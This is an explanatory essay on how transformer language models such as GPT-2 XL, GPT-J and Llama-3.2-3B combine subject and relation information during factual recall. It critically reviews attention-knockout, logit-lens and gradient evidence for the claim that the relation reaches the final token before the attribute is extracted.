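# Does relation information reach the final token before the subject's attribute is extracted?

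## How a model combines a subject and a relation

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. For "Beats Music is owned by", a model that learned the fact in training gives "Apple" the highest probability. Researchers call this factual recall and write each fact as a triplet: a subject (Beats Music), a relation (ownership, expressed by "owned by") and an attribute (Apple). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model needs both. "Owned by" applies to many companies, and Beats Music has other attributes, such as its line of business.

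In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) reported that in two openly available models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, information about the relation reaches the prompt's final token first, and the model then extracts the attribute from the subject in later layers. This account combines several claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

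### From prompt to prediction

GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) are decoder-only transformers, the same broad design as the Llama models. Such a network first splits the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). For the running example it does no harm to pretend that each word is one token:

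| Position | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beats | subject |
| 2 | Music | subject (its last token) |
| 3 | is | neither subject nor, strictly, relation |
| 4 | owned | relation word |
| 5 | by | relation word and last position |

The model predicts "Apple" at position 5, the last position. As the table shows, this position holds one of the relation words, so it carries a little of the relation before any layer has run. Studies differ in how they handle this. Geva and colleagues count every token outside the subject as expressing the relation but treat the last position separately, so their "non-subject positions" here would be "is" and "owned".

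The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector at a given position:

x^l = x^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

Here x^l is the vector after layer l, a^l is the update from the layer's attention part, and m^l is the update from its MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Each layer only adds to the vector, so x^l is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at position 5 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalizing step turns the scores into probabilities.

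An MLP works on one position at a time. It takes the vector at "Music", say, and returns an update for "Music"; no other token enters the calculation. Attention is different. It consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their results together, and each head computes its output at a position r from the vectors at other positions c:

output at r = sum over c ≤ r of A(r,c) · x_c^(l−1) · W_VO

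The weight A(r,c) says how strongly position r attends to position c. The head computes it by matching a "query" computed from the vector at r against a "key" computed from the vector at c. The matrix W_VO is fixed after training and determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The condition c ≤ r is the causal mask, which sets the weight to zero for every token after r.

Attention is therefore the only route between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Adding MLPs would not help, because they also operate within a single position. Any information from "Beats Music" that affects the prediction at "by" must have arrived through attention. It can arrive in more than one step, since "owned" can attend to "Music" in a low layer and "by" can attend to "owned" in a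 higher one.

The causal mask also limits where the model can combine the subject and relation. "Music" can attend to "Beats" but not to "owned", so the vectors at positions 1 and 2 are the same in every layer whether the prompt asks about the owner or the founding year. The model therefore cannot look up only the owner there. It must either hold a range of facts at the subject and select among them at a later position, or do the lookup itself at a later position. The restriction is looser when relation words come first, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in", because the subject positions can attend to them.

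### The three-step account

Geva and colleagues propose that the model does the first of these. In the lower and middle layers, MLPs add facts about the subject to the vector at its last token, "Music" (subject enrichment). In layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, one strong component of the MLP update for Beats Music corresponds to words such as "Apple", "iPod", "cloud" and "software". Meanwhile, attention carries information about the relation to the last position (relation propagation). Finally, attention heads in the upper layers bring the requested attribute from "Music" to "by" (attribute extraction). The evidence that relation propagation comes before attribute extraction is mainly from experiments that block attention. Blocking attention to the non-subject positions had an effect in lower layers than blocking attention to the subject did.

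Elhage and colleagues point out that where an attention head attends is separable from what it copies. Once the attention weight is set, the contribution of "Music" depends only on the vector at "Music", so relation information at "by" can change the weight but not the content. The usual description of the third step, in which the last position "queries" the subject for its owner, is therefore slightly misleading if taken literally. If the relation steers extraction inside the attention layers, it must do so by raising the weight that some heads give to the subject and lowering it for others, with different heads copying different kinds of attribute. The heads could also transfer subject information less selectively, and a later MLP at the last position could then combine it with the relation.

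### Three claims about order

"Earlier" here means "in a lower layer", not earlier in time or in the sentence. A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so "Music" can come before "owned" in the sentence and still affect the last position in a higher layer than "owned" does. The order of layers matters because an update at layer 10 can affect the queries at layer 30, but an update at layer 30 can't affect layer 10. Layer numbers are not comparable across models, since layer 20 is less than halfway up GPT-2 XL but about 70 percent of the way up GPT-J.

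Researchers mostly use attention knockout to find the layers in which a transfer of information to the last position matters. They stop the last position from attending to chosen positions in chosen layers and check whether the probability of the answer falls. Repeating the test across the layers, separately for the relation and the subject, gives a curve for each that shows how the effect varies by layer.

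*Peak order* is the claim that the relation's curve peaks in a lower layer than the subject's. *Strict order* is the claim that relation propagation finishes before subject information begins to arrive, so the two curves do not overlap. Strict order implies peak order, but not the reverse. *Dependence* is the claim that the extraction mechanism uses the relation information already at the last position, so the model would extract something else if that information were different. The following invented profiles describe a 48-layer model in which the effect of blocking the subject begins at layer 20, peaks at layer 30 and ends at layer 38.

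| Effect of blocking the relation | Peak order | Strict order |
|---|---|---|
| largest at layer 6, gone by layer 12 | holds | holds |
| largest at layer 6, fading slowly until layer 36 | holds | fails |
| small at first, largest at layer 34 | fails | fails |

Real curves can look like the second row. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked the subject, the relation, the first token and the last token separately. They found that GPT-2 models relied strongly on the relation tokens in the very early layers and gradually less in higher layers, while the subject mattered most in the late-intermediate layers. This is good evidence for peak order. It may also be compatible with strict order, depending on how long the tail is and how small an effect counts as zero. The study also applied a version of knockout to Mamba models, which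 process text through a recurrence instead of standard attention. Their subject curve looked much the same, but the relation mattered only in the later layers. So a network can do the task without an early relation peak.

Curves averaged over many prompts can overlap even if the relation arrives before the subject in every prompt. For example, the relation might arrive at layer 5 for some prompts and at layer 25 for others, with the subject always arriving ten layers later. An overlap in the averages is therefore evidence against strict order only if it also appears in individual prompts.

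None of the three rows shows whether extracting the attribute depends on the relation information. The order in the first row is as clear as it could be, but either of two mechanisms could produce it. Relation information at "by" may have steered the upper heads towards the owner of Beats Music. Alternatively, a low head may have read "owned" and raised the scores of company names in general, and a high head may then have read "Music" and raised the scores of everything associated with the subject. "Apple" would get both increases and have the highest total, and the order would be incidental because the total is the same whichever increase comes first. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that could act as the low head in this second explanation. These "relation heads" attend from the last position to the relation and raise many attributes of the right type, with little regard to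 the subject, although preliminary results suggested that this was less true in larger models.

Attribute extraction can also depend on relation information when some of that information reaches the final token later. The heads that extract the attribute need only some relation information from earlier layers, and in the running example "by" supplies a little from the start. Activation patching tests dependence more directly by replacing a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another and checking whether the output changes.

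Geva and colleagues make all three claims. They report peaks at different layers, describe "specific disjointed stages", and conclude that the last token uses the relation to extract the attribute. The first claim is closest to what a layer profile measures.

### The prompts, and reading a state as words

Much of the evidence comes from one collection of prompts, CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test methods for editing facts inside a model. Each of its 21,919 records therefore pairs a true fact with a false one that an editing method might try to insert. Studies of recall use only the true facts. The facts come from ParaRel, an earlier set of paraphrased prompts, and every relation has a few hand-written templates, such as "{} plays the sport of", where a subject such as "LeBron James" fills the blank.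 CounterFact has 20,391 subjects and an average of 645 records per relation, so the subjects vary a great deal but the relation wordings vary fairly little.

Researchers normally keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly because, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains, there has to be some knowledge in the model to localize. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue from the templates, kept the texts in which it named the correct object before any other capitalized word, and cut each text off just before that object. Geva and colleagues followed this procedure and obtained 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. Endy and colleagues used 672 prompts that all their models completed correctly, so that differences between models could not come from differences in the prompts.

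A side effect of this procedure is that the last token is whatever word precedes the answer, such as "by", "in", "of", or the final "the" in "Ludwig von Mises's domain of work is the". After "owned", the word "by" gives some information about the relation, but "the" gives almost none, so a model would have to bring in nearly all of the relation from other positions.

A correct answer also does not always mean that the model recalled the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) classifies 510 of the 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL as likely to rest on heuristics, such as inferring South Korea from a Korean-sounding name, and 365 as concerning facts too obscure for the model to have memorized. Some heuristics do not use the subject at all. For example, a model may favour "London" after "was born in" whoever the person is. The model then extracts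 no attribute from the subject, so the three-step account does not apply. The average profile includes both these cases and genuine recall.

The other common tool is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. It ranks tokens by applying the output matrix, which normally acts only on the final layer, to a vector from the middle of the network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that it works on both the residual stream and a single attention or MLP update. Geva and colleagues used it to define an extraction event as a layer where the attention update to the last position ranks first the token that the model goes on to predict. With E as the output matrix and a^l as the attention update at layer l, the condition is that the top token of E·a^l at "by" is "Apple".

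These rankings are approximate. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favours some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. This last limitation matters for the question of order because it affects the relation more than the attribute. The attribute is itself a token, so its arrival at the last position can show up directly in the ranking, but ownership is not a token and could be fully present at "by" without any word in the list indicating it.

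## Blocking attention in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout and base most of their argument about the order of the steps on it. Knockout examines how information moves from one position to another. Causal tracing, an earlier method from Meng and colleagues, instead locates information at a position by corrupting the subject's tokens and checking which hidden states bring back the answer when restored.

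### The procedure

An attention head computes its weights in two stages. It gives every pair of positions a score, and then applies the softmax function, which makes the scores for each attending position positive and scales them to add up to one. Before the softmax, the head adds a mask M to the scores:

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d + M)

Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is the length of the head's query vectors. The entry M(r,c) is normally 0 if position r may attend to position c, and minus infinity if c comes after r. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero. A knockout applies the same mask to positions that the model could otherwise attend to. To stop "by" from attending to "Music" in layer 20, one sets M(5,2) to minus infinity in every head of that layer. All other connections are unchanged, so "owned" can still attend to "Music".

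For a single prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability p of the token it predicts. This may be only the start of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".
2. Choose which positions to block: the subject positions, the non-subject positions other than the last, or the last position by itself.
3. Choose a layer and a window of k layers around it. Geva and colleagues used k = 9 for GPT-2 XL and k = 5 for GPT-J.
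4. Set the mask entries from the last position to the chosen positions to minus infinity, in all heads of all layers in the window. Run the model again and record the new probability p′.
5. Compute the relative change, 100 · (p′ − p) / p.
6. Move the window up by one layer and repeat.

Averaging over all of a model's prompts gives one curve for each choice in step 2. The windows cover 19 percent of the layers in GPT-2 XL and 18 percent in GPT-J.

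Blocking attention to some tokens also raises the weights on the others, because the weights must still add up to one. Suppose a head at "by" gives a weight of 0.1 to "Beats", 0.3 to "Music", 0.1 to "is", 0.3 to "owned" and 0.2 to "by" itself. Blocking "is" and "owned" removes 0.4, and softmax scales up the rest, so the weight on "Music" rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Blocking the relation therefore also strengthens the subject's contribution in the same heads.

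This redistribution can hide a real effect. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head that divides its weight equally between two positions with the same content. Blocking one position changes nothing, because its weight moves to the other, so an effect appears only when both are blocked. They call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined, although in newer models than GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The knockout procedure blocks a whole group at once, so it handles redundancy within a group but not between groups. If "owned" and "by" both carry the information that the answer should be an owner, blocking "owned" may have little effect even in a head that normally relies on it. A drop in probability is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one.

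### How far the probability falls, and where

In both models, blocking the subject positions lowered the probability of the answer most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60 percent. Blocking the non-subject positions lowered it by 35 to 45 percent at most, with the largest drops in lower layers. These drops are relative, so a 60 percent drop takes a probability of 0.5 to 0.2. Neither knockout eliminates the answer, which is to be expected because most layers are left unblocked and some of the answers may not depend on the subject at all.

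Nearly all of the subject information comes from the subject's last token. In a further test on GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues blocked every subject position except one. The probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent when they left only the first or second-to-last subject token open, but the prediction usually remained when they left only the last token open. This fits the causal mask, since "Music" is the only token in the name that can attend to the whole name.

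Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise against using probability alone and recommend the difference between the scores of the correct answer and a specific wrong one. One reason is that a model may contain a head that raises the scores of all names. Such a head affects the probability of the right name without helping to choose it, and taking the difference between two names cancels its effect. The same problem arises here if blocking "owned" makes "Apple" less likely, because the model may have lost only a general preference for companies, which would not show that the relation guides extraction.

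Averaging adds a smaller complication. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.36 and a fall from 0.1 to 0.04 are both 60 percent drops, but the first is almost three times as large in log-odds, which are closer to the scores that the network computes. For a single prompt, the same window does the most damage on both scales, because log-odds and probability rise and fall together. But the choice of scale can change the average because it affects how much each prompt counts.

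### What a window can date

Each point on a knockout curve shows the joint effect of blocking attention in k layers. In a hypothetical model, the relation moves to the last position only in layer 10 and the subject only in layer 16. A nine-layer window centered on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. The window centered on layer 6 covers layers 2 to 10, so it also includes layer 10 and lowers the probability just as much. The relation curve is therefore equally low at every point from 6 to 14. The subject curve is low from 12 to 20, so the two curves overlap from 12 to 14 even though the relation moves six layers before the subject.

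| Layers blocked at once | Relation curve is low at | Subject curve is low at | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | none |
| 5 | 8–12 | 14–18 | none |
| 9 | 6–14 | 12–20 | 12–14 |
| 13 | 4–16 | 10–22 | 10–16 |
| 21 | 1–20 | 6–26 | 6–20 |

The curves for two critical layers overlap whenever the layers are fewer than k apart. This blur is partly reversible. If the layers' effects simply add up, the lowest critical layer is four layers above the point where a nine-layer curve first dips, and the highest is four layers below the point where it last dips. For example, a first dip at point 6 puts the lowest critical layer at 10, and a last dip at point 14 puts the highest at 10. An overlap of a few layers between two nine-layer curves is therefore no evidence against strict order.

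Blurring can also reverse the order of the peaks. Suppose that blocking the relation in layer 5 alone causes a 10 percent drop, that blocking it in any one of layers 14 to 20 causes a 4 percent drop, and that the subject's effect peaks at layer 12. With single-layer blocking, the relation peaks at layer 5, before the subject. But a nine-layer window can cover all seven of the weaker layers, for a total drop of 28 percent if the effects add up. The relation's peak then moves to between layers 16 and 18, after the subject's. A claim about peak order is convincing only if the order stays the same with different window sizes.

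Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows produced larger drops, and at nearly every size, blocking the relation had an effect in the early layers and blocking the subject had one in the upper layers. The widest windows add little evidence for this order, since 21 layers are three quarters of GPT-J, and the narrow ones are more informative. The only exception the researchers name is single-layer blocking in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the relation made no significant difference in any layer. They name no such exception for GPT-J, so its two effects appear at different depths even when only one layer is blocked.

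Relation information may still move in GPT-2 XL despite the missing effect, and the study suggests that several layers process it. These layers may be redundant. If "by" can obtain the relation from "owned" in any of layers 4 to 8, blocking one of them has no effect because the other four still supply the relation, while blocking all five at once has the full effect. Alternatively, each layer may contribute too little for a difference to be noticeable when only that layer is blocked. Under either explanation, the relation arrives over several layers in GPT-2 XL, and the experiment cannot trace its arrival to a single layer.

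Zhang and Nanda measured how much using a window of layers can exaggerate an effect in GPT-2 XL. They restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in a corrupted run, first in several neighbouring layers at once and then one layer at a time, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. The single-layer peak, near layer 15, was fairly weak. They conclude that a result from a window should be attributed to the window as a whole, and they recommend trying single layers first. Because they restored MLP outputs instead of blocking attention, their ratios do not apply here, but the effects of blocking attention in neighbouring layers also need not add up to the effect of blocking it in all of them at once.

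Comparing studies is also difficult because Geva and colleagues label each nine-layer window by its central layer, while Endy and colleagues label it by its first. If layer 10 is critical, blocking it lowers the curve at labels 6 to 14 under the first convention and at labels 2 to 10 under the second. The labels may therefore explain part of any difference of about four layers between the two sets of curves.

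Even when the window is the right size, information can still pass between two positions in the layers below it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and block a range of layers partly to reduce it. They correctly add that an edge is critical if removing it damages the prediction, whether or not there was leakage. But leakage makes a small effect harder to interpret. If blocking "owned" in layers 26 to 34 changes little, the upper layers may not use the relation, or they may use relation information that reached "by" at layer 8 and stayed in its residual stream. Knockout shows where information moves to the last position, but the layer that uses it may be much higher.

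### Extraction events

The subject's curve shows at which layers the prediction depends on information passing from "Music" to the last position, but not what that information is. Geva and colleagues suspected that it was the attribute, and tested this by counting extraction events. At least one occurred for 68.2 percent of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7 percent in GPT-J, with extraction in an average of 2.15 and 1.9 layers per prompt, respectively. In GPT-2 XL, the events occurred in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject had harmed the prediction most.

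Attention picks out the attribute even when other words are more prominent at the subject. In the layers with extraction events, the attribute ranked around 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject's last token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, but first in the attention update. Some of this selection comes from associations in the heads' weights, which are the same for every prompt. For 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose W_VO matrix has the attribute among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to a list that includes "Macintosh", "Mac" and "Apple".

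Geva and colleagues then counted extraction events while blocking attention from the last position.

| What the last position could not attend to | GPT-2 XL (%) | GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| all subject positions | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| the subject's last token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| all non-subject positions, including the last | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| all non-subject positions except the last | 42.1 | 44.4 |
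| the last position itself | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| everything except the subject's last token and the last position | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| everything except the subject's last token | 23.5 | 31.3 |
| everything except the last position | 32.9 | 24.8 |
| everything except the first position | 0 | 0 |

In GPT-2 XL, the rate is 30.2 percent with the subject blocked and 42.1 percent with the non-subject positions blocked, if the last position can still attend to itself. The study's text instead gives 31.5 percent for the non-subject positions, which makes the two look about equally important, but the row labels indicate that this knockout also blocked the last position's attention to itself. The 42.1 percent figure is the fairer match for the knockout curves, whose non-subject positions exclude the last one. In GPT-J, blocking the last position's attention to itself as well makes almost no difference, and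 the subject clearly matters more than the non-subject positions.

Other rows show that extraction events are easily disrupted. In GPT-2 XL, stopping the last position from attending to itself lowered the rate from 68.2 to 39.4 percent, even though the vector at "by" stays in the residual stream regardless of attention. An event requires one token to rank first among 50,000 in a single layer's update, so a moderate disturbance may be enough to prevent it. The loss specific to the subject is therefore smaller than the full drop to 30.2 percent suggests.

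An extraction event also may not mark when the attribute first arrives. When the last position could attend only to itself, the attention update still ranked the final prediction first for 32.9 percent of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 24.8 percent in GPT-J. An update computed only from the vector at "by" cannot bring in information from "Music", so it must have repeated or strengthened something already present. Some extraction events in an ordinary run may do the same, so the lowest layer with an extraction event for a prompt is a better guide to the attribute's arrival than the average one.

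Geva and colleagues conclude from the table that the critical information is centred on the subject's last token and the last position. This is reasonable for GPT-2 XL, where the rate rose from 23.5 percent with only the subject's last token open to 44.4 percent when the last position could also attend to itself. In GPT-J, the same change raised the rate only from 31.3 to 34.8 percent.

MLP updates met the same criterion for 31.3 percent of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, MLP extraction followed extraction by attention in an earlier layer for 17.4 percent of prompts, and occurred without any extraction by attention for another 10.2 percent. By this measure, attention is the main mechanism but not the only one. If an MLP at the last position extracts the attribute, the subject information may have arrived earlier in a less specific form, in which case extraction would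 happen in a later layer than transfer.

These results don't show when relation information reaches the final token, because the relation has no extraction event of its own. In the table, fewer attributes are extracted when the last position cannot attend to the relation words. This drop doesn't establish that extraction from the subject depends on the relation, because the attention update is a sum over all the heads in a layer, and "Apple" may rank first only in that sum. Blocking attention to "owned" can then remove the extraction event even if the output of the heads that attend to "Music" is unchanged.

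### Which states are ready early

The two kinds of position differ in how much processing they need before their information is useful. Geva and colleagues measured how information builds up at the subject by projecting the representation of its last token onto the vocabulary, taking the 50 highest-ranked tokens, and counting how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rises through the layers to almost 50 percent. It depends mostly on the early MLPs. When they set the MLP updates to zero in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL, the share at layer 40 fell by about 88 percent. Doing the same to the attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent.

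They then tested whether extraction needs this build-up. They took the vectors at the subject positions from an early layer (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20, where 0 is the raw token embedding) and used them in place of the current vectors in the attention sublayers of all later layers. For example, a head in layer 35 would attend to "Music" as it stood after layer 5. Using early vectors at the subject positions reduced the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL by up to 50 percent. Using them at the non-subject positions had a weaker effect, and they infer that these positions are "ready" very early in the computation.

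The extraction rate was 0.05 with raw embeddings at the non-subject positions and 0.59 with vectors from layer 1, not far below the normal 0.68. So after a single layer, "owned" holds most of what extraction needs from it, and anything it picks up later, including information about the subject, matters much less. The very low rate for raw embeddings is weaker evidence. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task, so upper layers may work badly with vectors that have not passed through it.

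The experiment delivers the layer-1 state of "owned" to heads in much higher layers, and most extractions succeed. The relation is therefore ready early and could be transferred then, but it could also be transferred later. Determining when the transfer happens requires the knockout curves or another measure that follows information as it leaves a position.

Geva and colleagues provide one such measure in a gradient analysis. For each position i and layer l, they take the gradient of the predicted token's score with respect to the vector x_i^l and multiply it element by element with that vector:

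importance of i at layer l = ‖ ∇f(x_i^l) ⊙ x_i^l ‖

Here f is the score of the predicted token, such as "Apple". They then scale the values to add up to one across all positions in a layer. The result approximates how much the vector at a position still matters to the answer from that layer on. Unlike the knockout, it also covers indirect routes, because the gradient includes the effects of everything later layers do with the vector.

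For "Beats Music is owned by", "owned" matters only in the first few layers, after which the last position, "by", becomes more important. The subject stays important until much deeper. Averages over the prompts show the same pattern, with the subject relevant until about two thirds of the way through the layers and the relation only in the first few. Because "by" is the only token after "owned" in this prompt, any information from "owned" that the model still uses must have moved to "by". This supports an early relation transfer more directly than the readiness experiment does, and it doesn't depend on a choice of window.

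The scaling makes the values relative, however, so part of the relation's decline may be due to the growing importance of the last position. Gradients also share the problem of self-repair. Edin and colleagues derive the effect of a small change in one attention score a_j on the output z:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k · (g_j − g_k)

Here s_k is the attention weight on position k, and g_k is the change in the output per unit of weight on k. If all the positions with substantial weight have similar values of g, the differences between them are close to zero and so is the gradient, even when the head as a whole is important. This hides a vector's effect through queries and keys, but not its effect through the copied content. If relation information directs the upper heads' attention to the subject, it does so through queries, so a gradient analysis could understate this role in particular.

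### Peak order, strict order and dependence

The order of the peaks has good support in both models. It holds in GPT-J for single layers and wider windows, and in GPT-2 XL for every window in which the relation has a visible effect. The gradient analysis, which has different weaknesses, supports the same order. However, the evidence comes from two models of the same general type and prompts with limited variation in wording, so it gives little indication of how general the pattern is.

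The study's curves do not fully support its phrase "specific disjointed stages." In GPT-J, blocking attention to the non-subject positions lowered the probability by about 20 percent throughout layers 5 to 20, which extends 70 percent of the way up the network, although most of this effect disappeared when the last position could still attend to the prompt's first token. The five-layer windows blur a curve by only two layers on either side, too little for one early transfer to produce an effect across so many layers. Even if the first token's contribution is disregarded, a strict order would require some threshold below which an effect counts as zero, and the order would have to hold in individual prompts.

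The case for dependence is weaker than the three-step account makes it seem, because the order could simply reflect when each piece of information is ready. Relation words are ready after about one layer, so attention heads can transfer their information almost immediately. The subject needs many layers of MLP updates before its vector contains the attribute, so heads can't usefully transfer information from "Music" until later. The relation peak would therefore come early and the subject peak late even if the model only added the two contributions.

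One feature of the curves supports dependence. When a window blocks the relation in the lowest nine layers of GPT-2 XL, "by" can still attend to "owned" in the 39 layers above, and the readiness experiment indicates that "owned" would still be usable there. If the probability falls anyway, the later layers have not made up for the delay. Some step in the middle of the network may have needed the relation by then, as dependence requires. But the upper layers may also have few heads that attend to relation words, in which case the information is lost because those layers rarely retrieve it, not because it would arrive too late.

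Geva and colleagues came closer to a direct test by giving later attention layers an early version of the last position's representation. An upper head must then form its query at "by" without anything the position has gathered in between. They report that the first layer gave the largest gain for all positions, but they give figures only for non-subject positions other than the last. If the last position behaves similarly, a query with one layer of context is enough for much of the extraction. Extraction could then still depend on relation information that the last token carries from the start or receives almost at once, but not much on what the last position collects over the following layers.

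## Other model sizes and the Llama family

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are older models with a similar design, so the early relation peak might be peculiar to that design or to networks of about that depth. Endy and colleagues ran the knockout on three sizes of GPT-2 and on several Llama 3 and Mistral models. Their GPT-2 results agree with those of Geva and colleagues. There is less evidence for Llama, and the most detailed results, from a model with 3 billion parameters, show relation and subject information reaching the final token in the same range of layers.

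### Three sizes of GPT-2

The three GPT-2 models have 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and 24, 36 and 48 layers respectively. Endy and colleagues used the same 672 CounterFact prompts and a nine-layer window for all three. At every size, the relation's effect appeared in the early layers and then faded, and the subject's effect appeared in the late-intermediate layers.

Using only prompts that every model completes correctly may favour facts that are common or easy to guess. To check for this bias, the researchers repeated the analysis on individual models, including GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), using all the prompts each model answers correctly. They found the same patterns, with minimal differences.

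The smallest models lost much more probability than the larger ones. Endy and colleagues suggest that this is because the nine-layer window covers 37.5 percent of a 24-layer network. Blocking a larger share of the layers removes more of the alternative routes by which information could reach the last position, so the larger drop does not mean that small models rely more on the blocked tokens.

A fixed window also changes where an effect seems to lie. The horizontal axis in this study gives the relative depth of the window's first layer. Suppose that in each model the subject moves to the last position in a single layer exactly halfway up:

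| GPT-2 size | Layers | Share blocked by nine layers | Subject curve is low at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 24 | 37.5% | 17–50% of depth |
| 774M | 36 | 25% | 28–50% of depth |
| 1.5B | 48 | 19% | 33–50% of depth |

The subject's dip begins much earlier in the smallest model, although the transfer happens at the same relative depth in all three. An early relation effect is already near the left edge of the plot, so it cannot shift in the same way. This distortion tends to bring the two curves closer together in small models, so seeing the order even at 355 million parameters is some evidence that it is real.

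The width of the window also limits how precisely anyone can tell at which layer the relation arrives. The first window in the 355M model covers layers 1 to 9. If the effect shrinks when the window moves up to layers 2 to 10, then layer 1 probably mattered more than layer 10, but "very early" could still mean anywhere in the lowest third of the network.

Scaling the window with the model's depth would avoid most of this. Geva and colleagues blocked slightly under a fifth of the layers in both their models. The same fraction would be four or five layers at 355M and seven at 774M. Endy and colleagues make a similar recommendation after testing windows of 1 to 15 layers, mainly on Mamba models. With smaller windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones.

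The largest of the three GPT-2 models is about four times the size of the smallest, and the models otherwise have nearly the same design and training. The results show that the order doesn't depend on having 48 layers, but they provide little evidence about other model families.

In the Mamba models, by contrast, the relation effect came late at every size tested, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, a Mamba layer contains a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it, and this knockout leaves the convolution in place. In "Beats Music is owned by", the convolution could carry "owned" to "by" in the first layer without affecting the relation's curve, so an early transfer may have gone unnoticed.

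### Llama 3 and Mistral

To find out whether the difference between GPT-2 and Mamba comes from the architecture, Endy and colleagues added three variants of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. They list three features that the transformer models share:

- critical information passes from the subject to the last position in the late-intermediate layers;
- the last position's attention to itself matters little;
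- nearly all the models depend strongly on the first token, most of all in the final layers.

This list does not include early reliance on relation words. The researchers write that all the transformers show a consistent pattern, distinct from Mamba's, but they do not name the relation as part of it. They also describe the large effect of blocking relation words early as "unique to GPT-2", but they seem to be comparing GPT-2 with Mamba, not Llama, because the caption follows matching ones for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

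The description therefore supports a late peak for the subject's effect in Llama 3 and Mistral, but it does not establish whether the relation's effect peaks earlier, later or in the same layers.

Many transformers attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, a behaviour known as an attention sink. This matters when a study defines the relation as every token outside the subject. In "The headquarter of WWE is in", the relation then includes the first token, "The", and blocking it can damage the prediction for reasons unrelated to the relation's meaning. This may explain the first token's large role in GPT-J.

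Llama's tokenizer normally puts a start-of-text marker before the prompt. A study that counts this marker among the non-subject positions could find a large late "relation" effect that is really caused by losing the attention sink.

### Llama-3.2-3B: blocking attention

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by marking the relation words by hand. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, to explain why language models recall facts less reliably in some languages than in others. Their data cover ten relations, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument, with 477 facts in each of six languages. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the facts, and the researchers checked every one. The results below are for the English prompts.

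Lu and colleagues marked the most informative words for each relation. In "The primary instrument played by Ludwig van Beethoven is the", these were "instrument" and "played", and in "The official currency of Brazil is called the", only "currency". The last token is never a marked word in the English templates, so the last position starts with little or no information about the relation. They then blocked attention from the last position to the marked words, to the subject and to itself. They applied each block to a window of six layers, about a fifth of this network, and labelled the window by its central layer.

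A drop in this experiment is easier to interpret than a drop from blocking everything outside the subject, because it must involve words that express the relation. But relation information can still reach the last position through unmarked words. In the Beethoven prompt, "by" can attend to "instrument" and "played" in a low layer, and the last position can then attend to "by". If much of the relation information moves this way, the knockout understates its effect and may miss an early transfer altogether.

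Blocking the marked relation words and blocking the subject both caused significant drops in layers 10 to 20, which run from a little over a third of the way up the network to about 70 percent. Lu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of information move to the last position within this range. They do not report separate peaks, so this finding alone does not indicate which moves first.

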